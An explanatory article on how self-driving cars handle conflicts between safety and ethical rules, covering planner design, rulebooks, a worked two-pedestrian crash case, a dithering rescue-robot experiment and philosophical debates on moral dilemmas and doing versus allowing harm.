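# Conflicts Between Safety and Ethical Rules in Self-Driving Cars

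## What does it mean for a self-driving car's rules to conflict?

A self-driving car can travel on public roads with no human at the controls. Its automated driving system is the hardware and software that do the driving. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities, and Waymo reports having driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026).

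A self-driving car has to follow many rules at once. It should not hit people, leave its lane, run red lights, block traffic or throw its passengers against their seat belts. Usually it can follow all of these rules together. They conflict when every available action would break at least one. Many conflicts are minor and require little more than letting a wheel cross a painted line. In the hardest conflicts, the rule against harming people conflicts with itself because every option, including doing nothing, hurts someone.

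### How the car senses, predicts and plans

An automated driving system repeats a short cycle that the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) calls see, think and act. Waymo's cars sense their surroundings with lidar, cameras and radar. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses to capture the shape of the surroundings, cameras pick up street signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Software combines the sensor data into a picture of the objects around the car. The system then predicts what other road users will do next, but it can only estimate, since a woman standing at the kerb may be waiting for a bus or about to cross.

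The planner is the part of the system that compares possible trajectories and picks one. A trajectory is a path together with the speed at each point on it. The car follows the chosen trajectory only briefly before the planner uses newer data to pick another. In Gammelli and colleagues' example of a small drone, the planner runs about ten times a second. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h would move about 1.4 metres between plans.

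A planner cannot follow an instruction such as "drive safely", so engineers have to turn each rule into something a computer can calculate for a given trajectory. One of the two basic ways to do this is to set a limit that trajectories must respect. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) turns parts of the UK Highway Code into three such limits. A candidate action fails if it is too fast for the conditions, leaves too small a gap to the vehicle in front, or does not yield when the car should.

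The other way is to assign each trajectory a cost and choose the one with the lowest cost. The planner in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) sums a cost for departing from the desired speed and a penalty on the probability of a collision, then adds a very high further penalty if that probability exceeds 0.05. A cost that high behaves almost like a limit. Engineers use the term "hard constraint" for a limit that the planner may never break, and "soft constraint" for one that it may break at a high cost.

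Either way, it helps to know how badly a trajectory breaks a rule. A violation score supplies the number, with zero for full compliance. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) works through a car approaching pedestrians on a pavement and scores four rules:

- avoiding collisions with pedestrians, by the square of the speed at impact
- keeping to the lane, by how far the car strays from it
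- helping traffic flow, by the gap between the speed limit and the car's lowest speed
- passenger comfort, by the square of the difference between actual and comfortable braking

These scores have different units. To add metres outside the lane to squared metres per second, someone must first decide how to weigh one against the other, and much of the disagreement about rule conflicts is about that decision.

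Some developers train a single model to turn sensor data directly into driving commands, and such an "end-to-end" system may contain no written rules. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warns that the growing reliance of Waymo's competitors on these systems brings risks, because even the best AI models still hallucinate. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company's own cars also use a learned model to generate trajectories, but a separate onboard layer then checks each one against physical limits and traffic laws.

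Self-driving systems that learn how to drive still face rule conflicts. When every trajectory is bad, the system must still choose one, and its choice depends on its training examples and rewards. Waymo trains partly in simulation, with rewards and penalties, so someone has to decide what to penalize. A checking layer that rejects any trajectory with a risk of collision would reject every option if they all carried that risk, but the car would still have to do something.

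### Asimov's laws

The best-known rules for a machine come from fiction. Isaac Asimov, the American science fiction writer, first set out his Three Laws of Robotics in full in the story "Runaround", published in 1942:

1. A robot "may not injure a human being", nor may it, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
2. It must obey human orders, "except where such orders would conflict with the First Law".
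3. It must protect "its own existence", unless doing so would conflict with either of the other two laws.

The First Law forbids a robot from injuring people and also requires it to act to prevent harm. A robot that stands still will generally satisfy the first clause but can break the second. A parked car, for example, obeys the injury clause, but the inaction clause might require it to roll into the path of a runaway van to shield people on a crossing.

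In Isaac Asimov's "Runaround," two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. Danger near the pool brings the Second Law, which requires Speedy to obey orders, into conflict with the Third, which requires it to protect itself. The Second Law ranks higher, but one of the men gave the order casually. The makers had also strengthened Speedy's Third Law because the robot was so expensive. Speedy ends up circling the pool at the distance where the two laws balance. One of the men breaks the loop by putting his own life in danger, which triggers the First Law's requirement to protect humans. Speedy's laws behave less like a ranking than like penalties in a planner, which can cancel out.

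In "Liar!", from 1941, the First Law conflicts with itself. A manufacturing fault has made the robot Herbie telepathic. Herbie knows which truths would hurt people's feelings and tells them comforting lies instead, but the lies hurt them too. When the roboticist Susan Calvin points this out, Herbie cannot find a way to avoid doing harm and becomes catatonic.

In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall (2014) points out that Asimov wrote his laws of robotics to expose the weaknesses of such a system. Goodall then imagines a car that follows them literally. It could not brake suddenly to avoid a crash, because braking might give its occupants whiplash. It might refuse to leave the driveway, because entering traffic carries some risk of injuring a human.

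### Four kinds of conflict

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to write down a car's rules and used it on the cars of the self-driving company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with violation scores and a ranking that need not be complete. The ranking can place one rule above another, rank them equally, or leave their order unspecified, so two rules can conflict in three ways. A single rule can also conflict with itself.

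**Ranked rules.** A police officer waves traffic through a red light, so the car must disobey either the officer or the light. *DriveCombo* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on conflicts between traffic rules, ranks pedestrians' lives first. Further down, it ranks officers at the scene above traffic lights, lights above signs, and signs above road markings. Under this ranking, the car drives through the red light. If a child runs into the road and the oncoming lane is clear, the car crosses the center line to avoid the child. The car still breaks a rule in both cases, but its designers have decided in advance which one. Many designers make the ranking a strict priority order, in which no gain on a lower rule can make up for any loss on a higher one.

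**Equally ranked rules.** *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) sorts 25 rules into levels, with staying on the drivable surface and obeying traffic lights on the same level. Suppose a truck is about to run into the back of a car waiting at a red light. The car can escape by rolling into an empty junction or by mounting an empty pavement, and the ranking gives no reason to prefer either. The planner could compare the sizes of the two violations, if someone has put them on a common scale, or just pick one. The paper also puts yielding to cross-traffic on the same level as a limit on jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), though few human drivers would call those two equally important.

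**Unranked rules.** Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane, and the car can either wait behind it and hold up traffic or cross a solid line to get past. If the rulebook doesn't rank the two rules involved, the options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal either. If they were equal, shortening the wait by two seconds would make waiting the better option, but when the rules are unranked, the options remain incomparable. A fixed order for every situation may not be the right remedy. The *ScenicRules* benchmark (2026) treats its own ordering of rule groups only as a baseline, because different driving situations call for different priorities.

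A self-conflict is a conflict within a single rule. For example, if every trajectory hits a person, the planner cannot use the rule "Do not hit a person" to choose which person to hit, even if that rule ranks above all others.

### The two-pedestrian case

A car is travelling along a city street at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. Person A steps out 10 metres ahead. Person B is standing on the only path around A, 12 metres ahead of the car. The automated driving system takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

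During the reaction time the car covers 2.8 metres at full speed, which leaves 7.2 metres of braking before A, or 9.2 metres before B. The speed at impact follows from v² = v₀² − 2ad, where v₀ is the starting speed, a is the braking rate and d is the braking distance. For A, v² is 193 − (2 × 8 × 7.2), or about 78, so the car hits A at 8.8 metres per second. For B, v² is about 46, so the car hits B at 6.8 metres per second.

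| Trajectory | Person hit | Distance spent braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on without braking | A | none | 50 km/h |
| Brake in lane | A | 7.2 m | about 32 km/h |
| Brake and swerve | B | 9.2 m | about 24 km/h |

The car would need almost 15 metres to stop, so it cannot avoid hitting one of them. If the violation score is the square of the impact speed, swerving scores about 40 percent lower than braking in lane, and a planner that minimised only this score would steer into B. But B would be in no danger if the car stayed in its lane. Philosophers use the trolley problem to study whether that should count against swerving.

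The calculation makes swerving look better than it is because it ignores that turning uses some of the tyres' limited grip, leaving less for braking. If turning took up 4 m/s² of sideways acceleration, roughly 6.9 of the 8 m/s² would remain for braking, and the car would reach B at about 29 km/h. The two-pedestrian case uses the simpler figures of 32 and 24 km/h to keep the difference in harm clear. It also assumes that the system knows exactly where both people are and that neither of them moves.

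### Why a perfect car would still crash

At 40 km/h the same car would have stopped in 9.9 metres, just short of A, and there would have been no conflict. This doesn't show that a careful enough car would never face one.

Goodall argues that no car can be careful enough to rule out a crash. He borrows from robotics the idea of an inevitable collision state, in which every trajectory open to the machine ends in a collision. A robot can avoid such states if it can predict how everything around it will move. On a public road it cannot, even with perfect sensors, because drivers, pedestrians and animals move unpredictably. The best it can do is keep the probability of entering such a state low. Goodall gives the example of a fully working car stopped at a traffic light, which cannot avoid a distracted truck driver coming up from behind because queued vehicles surround it.

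The car also cannot treat every possible threat as a real one. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, describes a manoeuvre called the flying pass, in which a driver races towards a stopped queue and moves into a turning lane at the last moment. Until then, it looks like the start of a rear-end collision. A car that took evasive action every time would itself be dangerous. Taking human drivers off the road would not remove every threat either. Goodall counts 256,000 crashes with wildlife in the United States in 2000, 73,000 with pedestrians and 51,000 with cyclists.

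The safety record of self-driving cars has improved much since Goodall wrote. Waymo reported in 2025 that its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This makes unavoidable crashes rarer but does not refute the argument that some will remain. Goodall adds that a human driver decides how to crash in the moment, whereas an automated car follows logic that programmers developed months or years before.

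The two-pedestrian case in its pure form is surely rare, although a fleet that drives millions of miles a week will encounter more rare events than any single driver. Rule conflicts still deserve attention because milder ones occur every day. Goodall mentions the driver who crosses a yellow line to give a cyclist more room, which lowers the cyclist's risk but may raise the risk to someone coming the other way. He also discusses an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which a branch has fallen across the lane. A reasonable person would cross the double yellow line to get round it if nothing was coming, but a car that followed the law strictly would wait until someone cleared the branch.

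Even driving past people on a pavement involves a small conflict. Slowing down protects a child who might step out, but it delays the traffic behind and makes the ride a little less comfortable. A planner constantly resolves such conflicts using the limits, penalties and rankings its engineers gave it. Those same settings determine what the car does about A and B, whether or not anyone had such a case in mind when choosing them.

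## What happens when every option breaks the rule against harming people?

Roboticists have tested this conflict with real machines. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot that would leave its course to stop another robot, standing in for a person, from falling into a virtual hole. When two of these stand-ins were in danger at once, the robot often saved neither, although it had time to save at least one.

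### One robot and two people in danger

The robot's software gives every outcome a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole:

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

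If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that leaves the person least unsafe. Here the robot moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the person at low speed, which is bad for both of them but much better than the hole. Winfield and colleagues note that this closely matches Asimov's First Law, because the robot avoids hitting people except to save them from something worse.

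The hole in the experiment was a 60-centimetre square. The researchers gave the hole's position to the rescue robot, but the robots playing people could not detect it. They drove straight on and turned aside only for obstacles, so the rescue robot could save one by getting in its way. Every half second, the rescue robot's software simulated the next ten seconds for about 30 possible actions and scored the results. With one person in danger, the rescue robot succeeded every time.

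With two people in danger, it did much worse. In Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield gives the count for 33 runs: the robot rescued one person in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. The videos showed that it was dithering:

1. The simulation shows both people heading for the hole, and the robot sets off towards one of them.
2. Half a second later, the software simulates everything again from the new positions. It has no record of whom the robot set off to save.
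3. The two dangers are still almost equal, so a small difference in position or timing can now favour the other person, and the robot turns.
4. The turn uses up time, and the next round of simulation can reverse it.

In one failed run, the robot detected both dangers 5.7 seconds after the start, and by the 10.5-second mark it had missed its chance. In between, it had time to make nine or ten new decisions. It could not easily make up lost time because it could travel at most a metre in ten seconds, while the people covered 70 centimetres.

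The successes depended partly on luck. The robots never started two runs in exactly the same places, so the software sometimes detected the danger to one person first. The robot then began that rescue before the software took the other person into account.

Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two people. They left it out because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule, and because they wanted to test the robot on a balanced dilemma. They have a point about whom to save, but people who disagree about that can still agree that saving one person is better than saving neither, and the robot saved neither person in 14 runs.

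### Can a machine always decide in time?

In *Buridan's Principle*, the computer scientist Lamport (1984) argues that no design can completely rule out indecision. He starts from an old puzzle about a hungry donkey that starves exactly halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. His general principle is that no machine can be guaranteed to make an either-or choice within a fixed time if the choice depends on a continuously varying quantity, such as distance.

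The argument's one assumption is that a tiny change in where a physical system starts makes only a tiny change in where it is at any later moment. If one bale is at position 0 and the other is at position 1, a donkey that starts at 0 is still at 0 a week later, and a donkey that starts at 1 is still at 1. As the starting point moves gradually from 0 to 1, the donkey's position after a week must also change gradually, passing through the values in between. Some starting points therefore leave the donkey between the bales after a week, and the same reasoning works for any other length of time.

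Lamport applies this to a driver at a railway crossing without a barrier. The driver crosses safely if they arrive long before the train and waits if they arrive after it. By the same reasoning, some arrival times in between leave the car on the track when the train comes. In practice, such a driver starts to cross, hesitates and perhaps switches between brake and accelerator.

Random disturbance does not remove the problem. Vibration makes it impossible to deliberately balance a ball on a knife edge, but it is as likely to push a falling ball into balance as out of it.

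A self-driving car's planner can choose at once between options with stored scores of 46.0 and 46.1, because stored numbers are already discrete. Indecision can arise when a circuit converts a continuous input into discrete values, as when it digitizes a video signal. Engineers call this the arbiter problem and manage it by allowing the circuit enough time to decide. With good circuit design, the chance that it is still undecided falls exponentially with time, so a short delay can make this failure much rarer than other faults. Lamport's principle rules out a guarantee that the circuit will decide in time, but Lamport admits that nobody knows whether indecision would cause a crash once a year or once in an eon.

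The rescue robot had a more ordinary problem. Its software made each decision on time but kept reversing it, which can be as useless as never deciding. Cars also replan continually. In the two-pedestrian case, the car hits A about 0.6 seconds after it starts braking, which allows about six plans at ten plans a second. If those plans alternated between swerving and staying in lane, the steering would use some of the tyres' grip, leaving less for braking. If that reduced braking from 8 to 6.9 m/s² throughout, the car would hit A at about 35 km/h instead of 32 and might also clip B.

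Lamport's most useful example for cars is a tree in the middle of the road. A driver who maintains speed has to choose left or right before reaching the tree, and on some approaches the car will hit it. If the driver instead slows down according to how close the car will come to the tree, the driver can stop before choosing. The choice might still take a long time, but the car will not hit the tree. This works only if there is room to stop, which the car in the two-pedestrian case does not have.

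### Committing, braking and drawing lots

The simplest way to prevent indecision is to have the robot remember its first choice and keep to it. In *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) blame the robot's indecision on its lack of memory, yet they call sticking to the first decision "just as bad". That seems too harsh for their own experiment. The robot had time for one rescue, so if it had kept to its first choice, it would probably have saved someone in many of the 14 runs in which it saved nobody. The objection is stronger for a car. Its first choice is based on its oldest data, and if A jumps back onto the pavement, a car committed to swerving would hit B even though A was no longer in danger.

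A switching margin is a reasonable compromise. The car keeps its current plan unless another scores better by a set amount. This moves the balance point but doesn't remove it, as Lamport's argument would predict. But once the car has switched, the scores must reverse substantially before it switches again, so small sensor errors no longer make it alternate between plans. The margin doesn't make the original choice fair, since the car may have settled on hitting B only because its sensors detected A first.

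The car could also brake in lane whenever it cannot decide, but it would first have to decide whether it can decide, so Lamport's argument applies again. Braking in lane in every emergency would remove that decision, but the car would then hit a child who runs into the road even when it could have avoided the child by crossing into an empty oncoming lane.

A better default is to brake immediately and leave the lane only when the path around is clearly free of people. Some cases will still be borderline, but the car slows down while the software assesses them. In the two-pedestrian case, a car following this default would hit A at 32 km/h. That may be defensible, but the designers have still chosen in advance who gets hit.

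Choosing at random would treat A and B alike. The car would have to choose only once and keep to the result, because choosing again each time it updated its plan would make it switch back and forth between the options again. The philosopher Patrick Lin objects that an arbitrary choice between lives is made without deliberation, when there may be reasons to prefer one outcome.

The objection is weaker when the options are equal, because more deliberation would not reveal a reason to choose one over another. Designers can also deliberate beforehand and conclude that a lottery is the fairest policy. In the two-pedestrian case, though, the impact speeds are a reason to swerve, and B's initial safety is a reason to stay in lane. A lottery ignores both facts and exposes B to an even chance of being hit.

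### Do the rules contradict each other?

It is tempting to conclude that a rule that forbids every option must be faulty. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether such situations, which they call moral dilemmas, are even possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* sets out the argument that they lead to a contradiction. Applied to the two-pedestrian case, with "the car" as shorthand for the people who decide how it drives, it runs as follows:

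1. The car ought to spare A.
2. The car ought to spare B.
3. The car cannot spare both.
4. Anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both together.
5. So the car ought to spare both (from 1, 2 and 4).
6. Anyone who ought to do something can do it.
7. So it is false that the car ought to spare both (from 3 and 6).

Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other, so at least one premise must be false. Line 3 is a matter of physics. Line 4 is the agglomeration principle, which says that separate duties combine into one, and line 6 is the principle that "ought" implies "can".

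Bernard Williams's 1965 essay *Ethical Consistency* rejects agglomeration, the principle that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. His example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander whom a seer tells to sacrifice his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon cannot fulfil both his duty as a commander and his duty as a father. Williams argues that someone in this position thinks he ought to do each thing, either of which he could do on its own, but doesn't think he ought to do both.

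This solution blocks some conclusions that should follow. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, borrows the case of Smith, whose country's law requires him to fight in the army or perform alternative service. Smith is a pacifist and ought not to fight. Obviously, he ought to perform the alternative service, but deriving this means combining his two duties, which isn't possible without agglomeration. Beirlaen therefore proposes restricting agglomeration to duties that can be fulfilled together.

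The restricted version also suits driving. A car that ought to stay in its lane and ought to keep below the speed limit should do both, and a planner that treated the two duties as unconnected would be useless. When A and B block every path, the restriction prevents the impossible demand to spare both and leaves a duty towards each, but it does not determine which duty the car should fulfil.

Other philosophers keep agglomeration and give up "ought implies can". On their view, the car ought to spare both people even though it cannot. People say something similar when they admit that they ought to repay a debt but have no money. But an instruction nobody can follow gives no guidance. A planner that treats it as a hard constraint finds no solution, and hitting A at 50 km/h then counts as no worse a failure than hitting A at 32 km/h.

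The logician Ruth Barcan Marcus answered the charge of inconsistency with a definition. According to McConnell's *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts* (1988), she calls a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. Inconsistency in this sense is a worse fault than conflict in some circumstances. Williams gives the example of a man who thinks he ought to avoid all blood sports and also ought to go foxhunting, and who could not do both however his circumstances changed.

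"Do not hit a person" is consistent by Marcus's definition, because every car could obey it in a world where people never stepped out in front of cars. The definition applies even when the conflict involves only one rule. Greenspan (1983) describes Marcus's case of a doctor who ought to save each of two patients in equal need of attention but cannot save both. The situation makes saving both impossible, and rewriting the rule would not change that.

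This shows that the rule does not contradict itself, but McConnell points out that this does not help anyone in a dilemma. For example, a defence lawyer must keep a client's secrets and must also tell the court if the client lies under oath. The lawyer still has to choose between these duties, even though they would never clash in a world where clients told the truth. Engineers also need guidance in the actual world. They can use Marcus's definition to find rules that no car could ever obey together, but that check does not settle what the car should do about A and B.

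The remaining way out is to deny that the car has both duties. On this view, lines 1 and 2 describe considerations that normally determine what the car should do, but its actual duty, all things considered, is to spare one or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning people. Few people would say that the rescuer does wrong, whichever person they save.

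This view gives the clearest verdict on the rescue robot, which had a duty to save one person or the other, could have done so, and failed in 14 runs. The verdict on the car is less comfortable because the car faces two things it ought not to do, whereas the robot faced two things it ought to do. Some philosophers find "one or the other" less convincing in cases like the car's, because permission to hit either of two people is harder to accept than permission to rescue either of them.

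A second argument for a contradiction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers stronger, assumes that if we ought to do something, we also ought to do whatever it brings about. The car ought to spare A, and here sparing A means hitting B, so it ought to hit B. But it also ought not to hit B. People who believe in moral dilemmas usually reject that assumption. It does look doubtful here, since B could fairly deny that a duty to protect A creates a duty to run B over.

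The "one or the other" view is the most useful of these for engineering, even if it does not settle the philosophical question. It lets the planner rule out clearly worse options, such as hitting both people or failing to brake, without assuming that the rule against harming people ranks A and B.

### A tie, or no comparison?

If hitting A and hitting B were equally bad, any tie-break would be acceptable. But they may be incomparable, like waiting behind the delivery van and crossing the solid line. As in that example, we can check by supposing one option were slightly better, which would break a tie but can leave incomparable options unranked. Chang (2002) uses this test in *The possibility of parity* to argue about hard comparisons, such as between a career in accounting and one in skydiving.

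If pedestrians A and B stand side by side ahead of the car, and it must hit one of them at 32 km/h, the test gives a tie unless the options differ in some other way. If the car would hit one of them at 31 km/h instead, hitting that person becomes the less bad option.

In the actual two-pedestrian case, the car hits A at 32 km/h or swerves and hits B at 24 km/h. Someone might judge that neither option is better, because swerving makes the impact slower but hits a person who would otherwise be safe. If the options were tied, reducing the impact on B from 24 to 23 km/h would make swerving better. Most people who were torn would surely still be torn after that change, so for them the options were not tied.

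Philosophers disagree about what the test shows. Some conclude that the options are incomparable, a view covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Chang proposes instead that they can be "on a par", a fourth way of comparing besides better, worse and equal. In *The small improvement argument*, Espinoza (2008) objects that the test may show only that "better than" is vague and has no sharp boundary, just as no exact height makes a person tall.

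Espinoza's explanation has some appeal in the car case. If swerving meant only brushing B at 3 km/h, many people who hesitated at 24 km/h would accept it, and it is hard to believe that their answer changes at some exact speed in between. But real incomparability could also cover a range of speeds, with a clear answer outside that range, so the test alone cannot show which explanation is right.

It still matters for design because it identifies the cases where Lin's objection to chance is strong. In a tie, a coin toss doesn't override any reason, but when a small improvement fails to settle the matter, there are reasons on both sides and a coin toss sets them aside. A planner that always picks the lower impact speed has a different problem, because it treats a difference of 1 km/h as decisive and gives no weight to the fact that B had been safe.

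*The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* recounts another argument that real dilemmas exist. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that values come from different sources, which cannot always be compared, so some conflicts between them may have no resolution. If he is right, better sensors and more computing power would not always reveal a correct answer.

### What remains after a justified choice

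Suppose the car brakes in its lane and breaks A's leg, and everyone later agrees that this was the right choice. It would still be strange to tell A that there was nothing left to discuss. This is a problem for the view of morality that Williams attacked. On that view, as Fives (2024) describes it, a duty that loses a conflict is cancelled.

Williams and Marcus both used the guilt that remains after a choice to argue that real moral dilemmas exist. A person who has to fail one of two serious duties will feel guilty, and rightly so, whichever duty they fail. If guilt is appropriate only after wrongdoing, then they were bound to do wrong whatever they chose.

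Opponents reply that regret explains the feeling just as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an army medic who must amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic. The medic will deeply regret the pain but has done nothing wrong. Guilt includes a belief that one has done wrong, so anyone who insists that the medic should feel guilt rather than regret has assumed the point in dispute. Logically, this reply is convincing, since bad feelings after a choice do not prove that every option was wrong.

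But the person who was hurt may still be owed something. Someone who breaks a minor promise to help a person in need has acted rightly and should still make it up to whoever they let down. Apologizing or offering compensation therefore need not mean admitting wrongdoing. People who think the car was right to hit A can consistently think that somebody should pay for A's treatment.

It would be clearer who that somebody is if a human were driving. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a driver called Bill kills a boy who sleds under his car. Bill was driving safely, had the right of way and could not have seen the boy coming. He still feels terrible guilt, and most people would think less of him if he calmly announced that he owed the parents no apology. His guilt makes sense because he was the one driving.

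A self-driving car has no driver. Its passengers did not choose the trajectory and may not have been watching the road. The engineers who set its penalties did so months earlier, without A or B in mind. An engineer might well feel the same regret as Bill, but each contributed only a small part of the system, and private regret would do little for A.

The company that runs the car is a better candidate. Some philosophers hold that a group can have obligations only if it has, or should have, a central decision-making point. A company meets that condition, but a loose chain of suppliers may not. A company can pay compensation even if it made no mistake. It can also apologise, but a meaningful apology should explain why the car did what it did. If the car had swerved, B could reasonably ask why the company let it turn towards someone who had been safe. Replying that swerving had the lower score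 would explain what the software did, but not why the company chose that way of scoring.

The philosopher Lisa Tessman argues that some moral requirements are non-negotiable, meaning that no benefit can compensate for breaking them. Payment can make up for a delayed journey or a damaged bicycle, but on Tessman's view it cannot make up for some other losses.

A might also object to how fast the car was going before the emergency. At 40 km/h it would have stopped just short of A. If 50 was too fast for that street, the company partly caused the dilemma, and a good choice in the last second would not excuse it. The planner would still need a way to choose what to do once A had stepped out, but the company would have to answer to A for the speed as well as the choice.

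## Is causing a collision worse than letting one happen?

In the two-pedestrian case, swerving would reduce the impact from 32 to 24 km/h but hit B, who is in no danger until the car turns. A common argument for staying in the lane goes like this:

1. Doing harm is worse than allowing it.
2. A car that brakes in its lane only allows harm to A, while a car that swerves does harm to B.
3. So the car should brake in its lane.

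The conclusion also depends on how much worse doing harm is, since the difference has to outweigh the faster impact.

### Why doing harm might be worse

Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* illustrates the distinction with a driver called Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he reaches hospital quickly. In one version, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can get past only by pushing it down a slope, where it will crush a man called Victor. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but then he would reach the hospital too late. Victor dies in both versions if Bob saves himself. Intuitively, Bob may drive past the rolling boulder but may not push the one blocking the road.

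Woollard explains the moral difference between causing harm and allowing it by what it means for something to belong to a person. A laptop is not really yours if anyone may take it, or if you have to type up strangers' work on it whenever that would help them more than it would burden you. People's bodies belong to them in a more important way, so people need protection from harm and, within limits, permission not to help others.

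The distinction entered the debate about vehicles through Foot's (1967) essay *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. Foot imagines a runaway tram that can go down either of two narrow tracks, with five men working on one and one man on the other. She thinks the driver clearly should steer towards the one man, but that a judge may not frame and execute an innocent man to stop a mob from killing five hostages, although the numbers are the same.

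Foot explains the difference by arguing that the negative duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the positive duty to help them. Letting people abroad starve, as most people in rich countries do, may well be wrong, but sending them poisoned food would be much worse. The judge would have to break a negative duty to fulfil a positive one. The tram driver has a negative duty to everyone on both tracks and cannot avoid injuring someone, so he should do the least injury he can. Foot doesn't think allowing harm is always less wrong than causing it, because a man who starves his child to death is as much a murderer as one who uses poison.

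*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) describes a trolley whose brakes have failed and whose driver has fainted. A bystander can throw a switch to turn it away from five workmen and towards one. Doing nothing lets five people die, while throwing the switch kills one person. Thomson thinks the bystander may throw the switch, so killing one person cannot always be worse than letting five die. Yet a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor to get organs for five dying patients. Thomson uses "the trolley problem" to mean the question of why the bystander may act but the surgeon may not.

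*Thomson's Trolley Switch* (Shaver, 2011) reports that Thomson later changed her mind, and by 2008 thought people had been wrong to accept turning the trolley. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* argues that this later view is mistaken, and no solution is uncontroversial. Even on her earlier view, the bystander has a strong justification because turning the trolley saves a net four lives, whereas swerving into B only replaces one injury with a somewhat milder one. If the car were a bystander, the argument for staying in lane would be good.

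### Does a car that brakes in its lane only allow harm?

The car is in the position of the driver, because if it stays in its lane, the car itself hits A. Foot and Thomson agree that a driver who fails to turn kills the people ahead. Thomson thinks this is killing even though the driver may be "just sitting there, doing nothing", but she admits that it is hard to say exactly why.

Woollard's explanation is, roughly, that people do harm when an unbroken chain of events leads from their behaviour to the harm. When Bob pushes the boulder, it rolls down the slope and hits Victor. When he drives past, his only connection to Victor's death is that his car was not in the boulder's path, and that absence doesn't count as a link in the chain. In the two-pedestrian case, the car travels towards A and hits A, so it does harm to A. Woollard makes the same judgement about a driver who is too frightened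 to swerve while skidding towards a pedestrian. We treat the car as an extension of the driver's body, even if the driver doesn't move.

If this is right, the car does harm on either trajectory, and Foot's advice to do the least injury favours swerving into B. A car would merely allow harm if, for example, it stayed parked instead of rolling into the path of a runaway van.

Braking helps A, but it doesn't turn hitting A into merely allowing a collision, because a driver who slows down before running someone over has still run them over. Braking is also an action. The option closest to doing nothing is to carry on at 50 km/h, which nobody defends. Foot also warns against treating every omission as a case of allowing, since an actor who fails to turn up generally spoils the performance himself.

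A better reply is that the car was already heading for A before the emergency began. Staying in lane lets that danger continue, while swerving creates a new one. Thomson considers a case in which the five patients need organs because the surgeon carelessly gave them a harmful drug. If they die, he will have killed them, but he still may not cut up the visitor to save them. So endangering someone does not give you the right to rescue them by harming someone else.

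Thomson considers whether timing separates the surgeon from the driver. The poisoning is in the past, whereas the driver must choose now between driving into five people and driving into one. By this test, the car is like the driver, since it is still moving and can steer. But Thomson wonders why timing should matter so much, which leaves some room to defend staying in lane.

The argument is weaker still because engineers write the car's response in advance. A human driver might freeze, but engineers have to give the car some response. Woollard points out that programming a car to do something takes no more agency than programming it not to do it. An engineer who writes "brake and stay in lane" has made a decision about A as actively as one who writes "brake and swerve" has made a decision about B.

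Because the response is written early, nobody yet knows who will be A and who will be B. A pedestrian who could turn out to be either might prefer the rule with the lower expected injury, which here means swerving. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, discuss this approach of looking for a rule everyone could agree to. They find that it leads to a rule of minimising harm, and they reject it because it overlooks facts that matter in some crashes. They return to Foot and Thomson for those facts. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, describes the resulting distinction as one between "involved" and "uninvolved" parties.

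That distinction captures B's complaint better than the original argument. The car harms someone either way, but only swerving harms a person who was not already in danger. This seems to count for something, but it cannot count for much, because being uninvolved is partly luck. If the car had been one lane over, B might have been the person in its path. The distinction could justify staying in lane when the two injuries would be similar, but not when swerving would cause a bruise instead of a death. The difference between 32 and 24 km/h falls between these cases, and people can reasonably disagree about it.

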